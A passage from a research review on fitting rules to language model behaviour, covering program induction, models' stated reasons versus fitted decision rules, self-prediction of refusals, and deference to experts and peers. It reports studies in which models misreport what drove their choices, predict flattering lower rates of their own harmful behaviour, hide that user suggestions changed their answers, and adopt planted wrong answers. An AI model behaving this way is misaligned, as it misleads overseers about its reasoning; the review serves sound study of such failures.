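Tey and Jiang take the gap between 0.91 and 0.61 as a measure of how hard it is to choose informative inputs. The comparison is imperfect because the two set-ups used different models and only one of them trained on the test programs. Still, the grade calculator illustrates the difficulty, since the models tended to find the right structure but the wrong cut-offs, such as starting the A grade at 90 instead of 93.

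If marks are whole numbers from 0 to 100, only 90, 91 and 92 expose that mistake, and ten random marks include none of them about 74% of the time. Moving a cut-off between two neighbouring examples changes no prediction on the examples, so they give the search no basis for choosing a position. A code-writing model may then default to a round number, which could explain the $150,000 limit in the house program.

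A learner that chooses its own inputs can find a single cut-off quickly. It queries a mark of 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Seven queries are enough for 101 marks. However, the learner has to start with the hypothesis that there is a cut-off, and a grade calculator has several.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) extends this idea to programs in general. Its algorithm samples candidate programs from a language model and groups those that give the same outputs on a set of test inputs. Each group starts with a weight based on the probability the language model assigns to its programs. The algorithm then queries the input whose answer should reduce uncertainty most, discards the programs that gave a different answer, and repeats until one group holds more than half the weight.

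If the true program's group starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and every answer provides at least one bit of information, the algorithm stops after at most nine queries. Random testing needs about 300 inputs for a 95% chance of exposing a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs. The algorithm finds the right program only if no wrong group with a greater starting weight also fits every answer.

That condition often fails in practice. Chan and Cotterell tested six language models on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions, and compared their algorithm with an agent that chose its queries without a formal criterion. The algorithm improved accuracy for five of the models. The largest gain, for Olmo3-7B with ten starting examples, was from 11% to 33%, while Ministral-8B's accuracy fell. The models were overconfident, so the group with the most starting weight was right much less often than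 its weight implied. The algorithm also assumes that the target always gives the same answer to the same input. If the target is a language model that answers partly at random, one stray answer can eliminate the right program.

Choosing its own queries may also help the learner reason. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to work out hidden list-processing programs, rules for which strings of symbols are allowed, and an economic equation. Given randomly chosen examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10, while a Bayesian algorithm kept improving up to 100. GPT-4o kept improving when it could also make its own queries.

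The researchers then gave the same queries and answers to a second run of GPT-4o, which did worse than the run that had chosen the queries. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from testing one's own hypotheses, although the second run also lacked the first run's written analysis, which may explain some of the difference. Human experts examined 20 failures on the list-processing programs and attributed 17 to unnecessarily complicated hypotheses.

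### Preferring shorter programs

Infinitely many programs fit any finite table of examples. One of them stores the whole table and returns nonsense for every other input. Limiting a program's length rules out this kind of memorisation once the table is large enough.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical argument for short programs, based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, which assigns shorter programs a higher prior probability. A learner with this prior has a limit on its total prediction error, and the limit grows with the length of the shortest program that generates the data. The learner therefore predicts well if the behaviour has a short description, but whether a language model's behaviour has one is an open question in each case.

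Their algorithm, ROTE, predicts what an agent in a simulated world will do next. A language model sees the agent's recent steps and writes 30 candidate Python programs for its behaviour. ROTE then weights each program by

prior × ∏ p(action | program),

where p is 1 − ε for an action the program predicted correctly and ε/(n − 1) for one it got wrong, with n possible actions. If ε is 0.1 and there are six actions, one wrong prediction leaves a program with 1/45 of the weight it would have had after a correct one. A stray action is costly but, unlike in Chan and Cotterell's algorithm, does not eliminate the program.

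Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on agents that followed ten handwritten scripts in a grid world, such as patrolling the walls clockwise. ROTE predicted 52% of the agents' next ten actions, compared with 34% for a language model that predicted actions directly. In a household simulation where the agents were themselves language models, ROTE predicted 54% of next actions, compared with 33% for the best direct prediction.

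To test generalisation, the researchers moved scripted agents to a grid with a different layout and reused the programs without refitting them. The programs were less accurate there but still more accurate than every alternative. Unlike a memorised route, a program such as "go left until you reach a wall, then go right" still works when the walls move.

The evidence about length itself is weaker. Accuracy was higher when programs were shorter, and Jha and colleagues point out that length was not an explicit part of the likelihood. But their prompt asked for concise code, and each program's prior was the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are the pieces of text a language model writes), which tends to fall as a program gets longer. They also varied the number of candidate programs when comparing length and accuracy, so having more candidates to choose from could explain both the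 shorter programs and the higher accuracy.

Other researchers make simplicity an explicit goal. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied 90,000 choices from each language model in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple bots. To find programs that predict players' choices, they used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and builds on the successful ones. They scored each program separately on how well it predicted held-out choices and on its Halstead effort, which estimates from a program's operators and operands how hard its code is to understand. The programs output a probability for each move, so they can describe a player who acts partly at random.

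Wang and colleagues then compared the simplest programs among the best performers. The programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both learned which moves worked well and predicted the opponent, but the Gemini program tracked the opponent in more detail. The researchers treat the programs as hypotheses that may not match the causes of the behaviour.

### Programs behind wrong answers

Wrong answers can reveal more than correct ones about how someone reached them, because every correct method gives the same answer. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rules behind wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids linked by a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. In one puzzle, the least common shape turns red and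 the others turn blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches the output of a program that turns the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third.

The method, behaviour-conditioned symbolic synthesis, starts from a program that solves the puzzle correctly. The program is written in a special-purpose language with 160 functions for operations such as rotating a grid or finding the most common colour. A Gemini model receives the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong answer, and proposes changes to at most two, four or eight lines. It makes five attempts at each limit. Software applies the changes, deletes any lines that no longer affect the result, and runs the program. It keeps a program only if the output matches the wrong answer, though grids of at least ten cells may have up to two mismatched cells.

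The researchers first removed likely slips, such as near misses, blank grids and copies of the input. The method reproduced 49.1% of the remaining 7,402 wrong attempts, which came from 1,387 people. The researchers also collected ten answers per puzzle from two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the latter at three levels of reasoning effort. The models attempted only the 400 puzzles with handwritten solutions, so the table uses people's results on the same set.

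| Solver | Correct answers | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening (percentage points) | Reproduced answers whose program fits at least one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.4% | 13.9 | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 | 41% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 | 40% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.1 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 | 16% |

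For comparison, the researchers enumerated more than 16 million programs that each differed from a correct program by a single edit. The edited programs reproduced only 25.8% of people's wrong attempts on the same puzzles, about half as many as the guided search. Many errors therefore need several edits at once.

Programs for people's wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the correct programs, but the method itself tends to shorten code because it deletes unused lines. As a second control, the researchers used the method to reproduce correct answers, and those programs were 5.2% shorter. The difference of 13.9 points is the extra shortening in the table. It suggests that people often apply a simpler rule than the right one, and that models do so more when they reason less.

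This control does not remove one bias. The method can replace lines but not add them, so it will mostly miss wrong rules that are more elaborate than the right one. Errors from such rules are probably among the half of errors that the method cannot reproduce, and the finding about simplicity may not apply to them.

For 76% of the human answers that the method reproduced, the program fits none of the examples (last column). Someone who inferred a rule from the examples should usually have one that fits at least one of them. Some people may have understood the rule and applied it badly, but many of these programs may not be the rule the person used. The programs for Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort are more convincing in this respect.

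People and models made broadly similar kinds of mistakes, most often basing a choice on the wrong property, such as position instead of frequency. But programs that reproduced models' errors inserted arithmetic, such as doubling a number, in 10–16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people's errors. People were more likely than models to skip a single drawing or colouring step.

LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human from model errors by the functions each program added or removed. Given one error of each kind from the same puzzle, the classifiers ranked the pair correctly 65–69% of the time, where chance is 50%. The classifiers did better on the weaker models, but could not reliably separate people's errors from those of the two configurations that solved more puzzles than people did. People and models also struggled with different puzzles. Their success rates across puzzles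 correlated at only 0.30–0.34, compared with 0.49–0.82 between model configurations.

Another apparent difference between people and models is less certain. When a program that reproduced a human error fitted some of the examples, it was more likely to fit the first ones than the last. On the 56 puzzles where people and every model configuration made errors, only GPT-OSS at high effort showed the same pattern. Across all the puzzles, however, GPT-OSS showed it at every effort level.

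### Several programs for one answer

The method typically found two or more programs for each wrong answer it reproduced, so LeGris and colleagues tested how often it found the right one. They introduced known errors into correct programs, ran the altered programs to produce 148 wrong grids, and gave the grids to the method. With up to three edits allowed, it reproduced 99.3% of the grids but recovered the exact altered program in only about two-thirds of cases.

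In one puzzle, single cells should grow into three-by-three squares of a new colour, but the wrong answer leaves the centre of each square unchanged. A program can produce this wrong answer by recolouring only the background around the centre, or by leaving out the step that fills the square. Real errors are probably more ambiguous than the planted ones. Of the 148 planted errors, 124 changed a single line, whereas the human errors that the method reproduced needed almost three edits on average.

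A new test grid could often separate rival programs, provided they give different outputs on it. Testing a language model on a new grid takes only another query, and Chan and Cotterell's algorithm offers a way to choose the grid. Programs that agree on every possible grid would remain indistinguishable by their outputs.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead use programs to reproduce the behaviour of its components. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) does this for attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on other words in the text. A language model wrote Python programs to predict each head's attention pattern from the text alone. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, with a median overlap of up to 70% between predicted and actual patterns.

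Hayes and colleagues then replaced a quarter of the heads with their programs. In the best case, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 16%, and the models still performed well on question-answering tests. These results are best compared with the effect of switching off the same heads, because language models can often lose some heads without much harm. Even a program that perfectly reproduced a head's attention would show only where the head directs attention, not how it calculates this.

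## The rule behind a choice and the reason the model gives

Fitting a rule to a model's behaviour can take thousands of queries, but asking the model for its rule takes only one. If the model's explanations reliably identified what determined its answers, much of rule induction would be unnecessary.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) fitted a rule to each model's decisions, used it to infer which consideration mattered most in each decision, and compared that consideration with the one named in the model's output.

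### Inferring what drove a choice

Each problem has two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In the drugs theme, the attributes are efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model must pick the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years. The other two themes, policy and software, use the same problems with different labels. Each option is better than the other on at least one attribute, so every problem involves a trade-off.

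Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to fit the rule and held out 100 for testing. They wrote each problem in four versions, varying the order of the attributes and which option came first, and ran each version three times. For every theme, each model setting produced 4,800 answers for fitting and 1,200 for testing. The eight settings were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with more and with less reasoning. The models replied with a choice and the attribute that mattered most for it, such as "A. Safety."

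The fitted rule is a logistic regression, which works like a scorecard but converts the total into a probability. Code low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and let d_f be option A's level on attribute f minus option B's. If p is the probability that the model chooses A, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ_f β_f d_f.

The weights β_f measure how much each attribute affects the model's choice, and β₀ measures any general preference for the option labelled A. Each attribute contributes β_f d_f, which favours A if positive and B if negative. The driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the rule predicts.

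Some made-up weights show how this works, with β₀ set to zero.

| Attribute | Option A | Option B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | medium | high | −1 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Safety | high | medium | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Durability | low | low | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Adherence | high | low | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The contributions add up to 0.7, so the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.7), or 0.67. The rule predicts A, and the driver is adherence. Adherence has the smallest weight, but the options differ most on it. Efficacy has the largest weight but favours B. If the model chose A and gave safety as its reason, that would count as a mismatch, although safety contributed almost as much as adherence.

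### Predictable choices, less predictable reasons

For comparison, Freedman and Toni tested two rules that need no fitting. One picks the option that is ahead on more attributes, and the other adds up the differences with equal weights.

| Theme | Choices matched by counting | Choices matched by equal weights | Choices matched by fitted rule | Model names the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 62.4% | 70.3% | 77.9% | 57.4% |
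| Policy | 63.8% | 68.6% | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | 63.9% | 68.7% | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All | 63.4% | 69.2% | 80.4% | 61.0% |

The fitted rule beats equal weights by 11 points overall, so the models weigh some attributes more than others. Its accuracy is also close to the maximum that randomness in the answers allows. Two answers to the same problem, across versions and repeats, agreed only about 73% of the time. Solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73 gives p = 0.84, so a rule that ignores how a problem is presented could match at most about 84% of answers.

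Freedman and Toni also replaced durability with an attribute that should not matter, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named it in at most 0.3% of answers, and it was the fitted rule's driver in at most 1.6%, so neither the models' stated reasons nor the rule's drivers were random. This control is easy to pass, though, because general knowledge about drugs is enough to rule out a label border. It does not test whether a model can identify which of several sensible attributes decided its choice.

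The 61% figure partly reflects how Freedman and Toni define the driver, which always favours the option the rule predicts. In 19.6% of answers the model picked the other option, so naming any attribute that favoured its choice counted as a mismatch. If models only name attributes that favour what they chose, all the matches fall within the remaining 80.4% of answers, and the match rate there would be 61.0 / 80.4, or 76%.

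If every level was equally likely, a model that named one of its choice's advantages at random would name the driver about two-thirds of the time, which is the baseline for the 76%. The baseline is this high because the chosen option was ahead on just one attribute in roughly 40% of problems, leaving only one sensible reason to give. On average, then, the stated reason adds only modestly to what can be inferred from the choice alone.

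How often the models named the driver varied widely across settings. On policy, GPT-5-mini with more reasoning named the driver in 85.2% of answers, and the rule predicted 89.0% of its choices. On software, GPT-5-nano with less reasoning named the driver in 36.8% of answers, although the rule predicted 86.5% of its choices. More reasoning raised the match between the stated reason and the rule for both GPT models and Qwen in every theme. The match fell for Ministral, but for that model Freedman and Toni compared two separately trained versions.

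They found a similar gap in six-attribute problems about protecting a hospital from cyberattacks. The rule predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen's, but GPT-5-mini named the driver in 64.4% of its answers and Qwen in 56.0%. In these problems the driver always favoured the option the model chose, so the definition of the driver cannot explain the gap.

### Misreport or wrong driver?

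When the attribute a model gives as its reason differs from the one the fitted rule identifies, the model may have misreported what decided its choice, or the rule may have identified the wrong attribute. The rule's fidelity to the model's choices cannot establish which explanation is correct, as Sovrano's work with planted triggers showed.

Some mismatches occur when two considerations contribute almost equally to the choice, as adherence and safety do in the example. Freedman and Toni sorted the answers by the gap between the two largest contributions to the chosen option. The model's stated reason didn't match the rule in 42% of answers in the quarter with the smallest gaps, compared with 11% in the quarter with the largest.

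The choice of formula seems to matter little. One alternative rule, which gave separate weights to one-step and two-step differences, identified the same driver as the original rule in about 96% of cases. Another, which estimated a probability for each combination of differences, did so in about 93%. The models' stated reasons matched the alternative rules no better than they matched the original. But all three rules were fitted to the same choices and could share a mistake.

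The most direct evidence comes from changing the problems. Freedman and Toni removed an attribute, or equalised it by setting it to medium for both options, and asked the model to choose again. In the example, equalising adherence lowers the total from 0.7 to −0.3, so the rule predicts a switch to B.

They ran these tests on GPT-5-mini, Qwen and Ministral, each in one theme and with less reasoning. In 314 cases, the model named a different attribute from the one the rule identified. Removing the rule's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Equalising the attributes instead of removing them gave 59.6% and 30.6%. Some choices would have changed anyway because the models answer partly at random, but this affects both figures and is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

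These results favour the first reading, that the models misreport, at least on average, but they don't settle individual cases. Equalising safety in the example would also switch the prediction to B, because the total would fall to −0.2. A model might also name the attribute it generally treats as most important, even though the prompt asks about one particular choice. And the tests show only that choices are sensitive to an attribute, not that the network calculates anything like a weighted sum.

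Freedman and Toni describe the models as having "superficial beliefs", meaning that the models behave as if guided by priorities they can only partly state.

### Models predicting their own refusals

A model's prediction of its own behaviour is easier to check than the reasons it gives. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then gave them each request in a fresh context and recorded what they did. The requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, and paraphrases brought the total to about 900 tests per model.

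Gondil separates a model's ability to tell its refusals from its other responses from any general tendency to predict refusal. Let H be the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and F the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means that the model predicts refusal too readily.

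| Model | Accuracy | d′ | c | Accuracy at top confidence | Share of predictions at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 96.4% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.33 | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.18 | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 76.3% | 79.1% |

Llama discriminated about as well as the Claude models but predicted far too many refusals. Its most confident predictions were also less accurate than its predictions overall.

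All four models were less accurate on requests they refused only some of the time. When the refusal rate was between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, accuracy was 75–79% for the Claude models, 66–69% for GPT-5.2 and 56–67% for Llama. A single fixed prediction for such a request could be right at most 80% of the time, so the Claude models were near that limit.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, such as declining a request but offering something related. When he counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 points for the Claude and GPT models, and GPT-5.2's fell to 56.8%. Llama rarely gave partial refusals, and its accuracy hardly changed.

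These scores look less impressive next to a simple rule. Gondil reports that models refused 0.3% of the borderline requests (level 3) and 57% of the likely harmful ones (level 4). If they answered everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at level 5, the rule "refuses at levels 4 and 5" would be right about 93% of the time, as good as Sonnet 4 and better than GPT-5.2 or Llama. A model could predict most of its refusals from knowing only that AI systems usually refuse harmful requests.

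### Knowledge of itself or of AI in general

One way to test this is to ask the same questions about other AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did so with nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, discrimination and lying under pressure, using models that included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model predicted how often it would show a behaviour under various conditions, and the researchers correlated its predictions with the measured rates.

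| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. A model's predictions about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with a correlation of 0.25 for other models and 0.27 for itself. Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 9 to 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The frontier models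 were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

Blandfort and Pawar did not test refusals, and Gondil's models were accurate on a much simpler question. But Gondil did not ask one model to predict another's refusals, so we cannot tell from his results how much of that accuracy came from self-knowledge and how much from general knowledge about AI.

Researchers can also ask a model to state its refusal rule. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), an audit of stated safety policies, the rule DeepSeek-V3.1 gave was to refuse all requests that depict or promote sexual violence, however the user frames them. This rule is easy to test because a single answered request would contradict it.

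### Describing a rule learned in training

We have no known rule for a model's preferences and refusals, so we can't check the model's description of them against one. Planting a rule solves this, as it did for search methods. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a dataset with 29 kinds of simple rule for labelling short strings of words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". Altered inputs, such as misspelled words, test whether a model follows the intended rule.

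After further training, GPT-3 labelled more than 90% of inputs correctly for ten kinds of rule, including altered inputs. When asked to state the rules in its own words, it got none of 200 right. Training it on correct explanations left the score at zero for seven of the ten kinds. GPT-4, without further training, stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, though only on the three kinds of rule it applied best.

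In both tests, the prompt included labelled examples. GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from them as a person would, without knowing anything about itself. GPT-3 failed even with the examples.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made for 100 fictional decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each decision-maker had random weights for five attributes, and the weights never appeared in the training data. They then used logistic regression, much as Freedman and Toni did, to infer each model's weights from new choices, and in separate conversations asked the model to report its weights.

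The reported and inferred weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned the weights, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result. Training on correct reports for half of the decision-makers raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. It also raised the correlation for preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

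An accurate report does not prove that a model is examining its own workings. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning the weights may also have taught the models to report them. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) distinguish a model's stored knowledge about itself from its monitoring of a decision as it happens. Stored knowledge would be enough to predict behaviour if it stayed current. Keeping it current may be difficult, because when Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour.

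A model can also learn to follow a rule before it can report the rule accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen3-32B and tracked it during training. At an early checkpoint, the weights inferred from its choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the inferred weights at only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained on reports. Smaller Qwen models trained in the same way learned to choose well but not to report accurately.

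Atkinson and colleagues then looked for the difference inside the network. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and estimated how much each component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. In accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of 64. In inaccurate ones, choosing relied most on layer 49, which may be too late for the parts of the network that produce reports to use the information.

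An intervention supported this. When only the components that mattered most for one task were switched on, accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of performance on the other task. However, the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so a low score does not show that a particular model's report is wrong.

Training a model to follow a rule can even make it less likely to report that rule. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave five common ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of its recipes. The share of ingredient lists without any of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked which ingredients it would avoid, the original model named an average of 0.48 of the five, while the trained versions named 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method.

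Agarwal also reports that the model could predict its use of each ingredient with 87.8% accuracy, better than probes of its activations. But in that analysis the model avoided garlic only 19% of the time, which is impossible if it omitted all five ingredients 90% of the time. The 87.8% figure probably describes a different version of the model and is weak evidence about whether the trained versions could identify their rule.

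### Training models to report what changed their answers

Removal tests can also supply data for training models to report their reasons more accurately. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with a user's suggested answer, then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was present and at most once in the four trials without it. A model should say the suggestion influenced its answer only in those cases.

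Zhou and colleagues scored each model by averaging its accuracy on suggestions that had changed its answer and on suggestions that had not, so chance is 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The other two did so more often, but also credited many suggestions that had made no difference.

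The researchers then trained four smaller open models on their own answers, correcting only the final statement of what each answer had relied on. Scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The improvement carried over only partly to kinds of information missing from the training data, and training on user suggestions alone made reports about other sources worse. Accurate reports therefore still require behavioural tests to provide the training labels and to check the reports on new kinds of input.

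## When models defer to experts, users and other models

A prompt may contain a user's opinion, an expert's verdict, another model's answer or a record of past decisions, and any of these can change the model's output. A model defers when it gives an answer because someone else endorsed it. If deference followed a short rule, such as "adopts any answer that an expert gives", people could predict when bad advice would mislead a model.

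No published study appears to have searched for a rule for when models defer and reported its fidelity on held-out data. The weighted rule that Freedman and Toni fitted to choices would suit the task. Researchers have instead measured how much each feature of the advice affects deference on average. Some publish enough detail for a reader to write a rule from their figures and calculate how often it would be right.

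### Varying the speaker, the tone and the argument

A factorial experiment varies several features of a prompt, called factors, in every combination and keeps the rest fixed. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B 300 multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly in seven screening runs. Each prompt included a note endorsing a wrong option. The note came from the session organiser, a professor or another participant. It was assertive or hedged, with or without a persuasive false argument. It appeared in the system message, just before the question or after the answer options, giving 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations.

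A factor's main effect is the average change in the outcome when that factor changes. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the other. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, estimate both with logistic regression. For two factors, this adds an interaction term to the kind of formula that Freedman and Toni used:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂.

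Here p is the probability that the model defers, each x is +1 or −1 depending on the factor's setting, and β₁₂ measures the interaction.

Ni found that the effect of a note's position depended strongly on whether the note contained an argument. Moving the note from after the options to before the question lowered Qwen's error rate by 7.8 points without an argument but raised it by 27.3 points with one. The average effect, a rise of about 10 points, is not accurate for either kind of note.

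Changing only the source of a claim is hard. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the prompt said that a student "guessed" an answer but that other sources "chose" one, so the verb could explain part of the difference between the student and the other sources. Ni changed only the speaker's name and role. Attributing a note to the organiser or the professor instead of another participant raised errors by about 10 points when the note contained no argument and by about 25 when it did. Each added feature also multiplies the number of prompts needed. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) lists eight dimensions along which a user's claim can vary, and testing every combination of just two settings for each would require 256 versions of every question.

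### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three data sets. Each prompt reported that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time, so it provided no evidence about which answer was correct.

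| Data set | Adopts a wrong answer from nine experts | Adopts a wrong answer from nine models | Errors without advice, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| ETHICS (moral judgments) | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

The last column matters because a model that errs without advice will often match a wrong answer by coincidence. On BoolQ, nine other models therefore had only a modest influence, while nine experts had a large one. Friends had about as much influence as other models. In a regression across all the data, the odds of agreement were about 2.7 times as high with the expert label as with the label for other models.

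Despite this effect, the expert label predicts single answers poorly. On BoolQ questions where nine experts or nine models gave the wrong answer, the rule "the tested model adopts the answer only if it comes from experts" is right for 36.5% of the expert cases and 84.0% of the others, or 60% overall. Always guessing that the tested model won't adopt the answer is right 74% of the time. If a factor has two equally common settings and changes the outcome by d percentage points, a rule based on that factor alone is right 50 + d/2 percent of the time. A rule based on a 20-point effect can therefore be less accurate than a constant guess, even when the effect is statistically well established.

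The rule lacks a predicate for how strongly the model favours its own answer. For Llama on BoolQ, Bajaj and Tiganj measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no" in the model's output probabilities. When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the log-odds shifted towards it by an average of 7.97, compared with 3.70 for other models and 2.31 for friends. The average expert shift would reverse an answer that Llama initially favoured by log-odds of 5, but not one it favoured by 10. The average shift from other models would reverse neither. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found in eleven frontier models that the effects of pushback were several times larger on questions where the model was close to undecided.

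In a second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj gave the tested model one human's answer and one other model's answer, which always conflicted. When the human was an expert and the tested model changed its original answer, it adopted the expert's answer in 91% of cases on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. When the human was a friend, most changes were to the other model's answer.

But the models changed only 7% of their answers on BoolQ and StrategyQA and 13% on ETHICS with an expert. Each question appeared twice, with the two sources swapping answers, so the expert contradicted the model's original answer exactly half the time. The models therefore switched to the expert's answer in about 13% of the cases where the expert contradicted them on the first two data sets, and 21% on ETHICS. "Keeps its original answer" is a much better rule here than "sides with the expert".

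Group labels can affect how models defer to peers in strange ways. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) showed 12 open models a wrong answer endorsed by seven peers. The models adopted it 16.7% of the time if the peers belonged to their own group, such as an arbitrary "Group Blue", and 7.6% if they belonged to another. Adding a dissenter from the other group who gave the correct answer raised the own-group rate to 21.4%. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. All of these rates are well below 50%, so even a rule that described them accurately would still predict that a model will not adopt the wrong answer in a typical case.

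### Deference under uncertainty

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measures how much weight models give to advice of known accuracy. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received one private clue and the opinions of one to three human or AI advisers. The prompt stated that each clue or adviser was right 55% of the time in a legal task, 66.7% in a medical one and 70% in an investment one. An ideal reasoner would give every source a weight of 1.

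| Task | Accuracy of each source | Weight on private clue | Weight on human advisers | Weight on AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The models gave advisers too much weight only in the legal task, where the evidence was weakest. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards social conformity under high uncertainty. A simpler possibility is that the models adjusted too little for the advisers' stated accuracy. A source that is right with probability q should shift the log-odds by log(q / (1 − q)), which is 0.20 in the legal task and 0.85 in the investment task. Multiplying these values by the models' weights gives actual shifts of about 0.31 and 0.60 per adviser. The models therefore responded less to each adviser in the legal task, but the reduction was too small.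 Each accuracy level was also paired with a different subject, so the legal setting itself could have contributed.

Models gave human and AI advisers equal weight, which seems to conflict with Bajaj and Tiganj's results. But these advisers had the same stated accuracy, while the word "expert" implies that someone is more likely to be right. Models may respond more to implied reliability than to whether the adviser is human.

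The weights predict individual decisions only loosely. When the clue and the advice cancelled out, the models followed the advice 60% of the time in the legal task, 46% in the medical task and 39% in the investment task.

### The best short rule for Qwen

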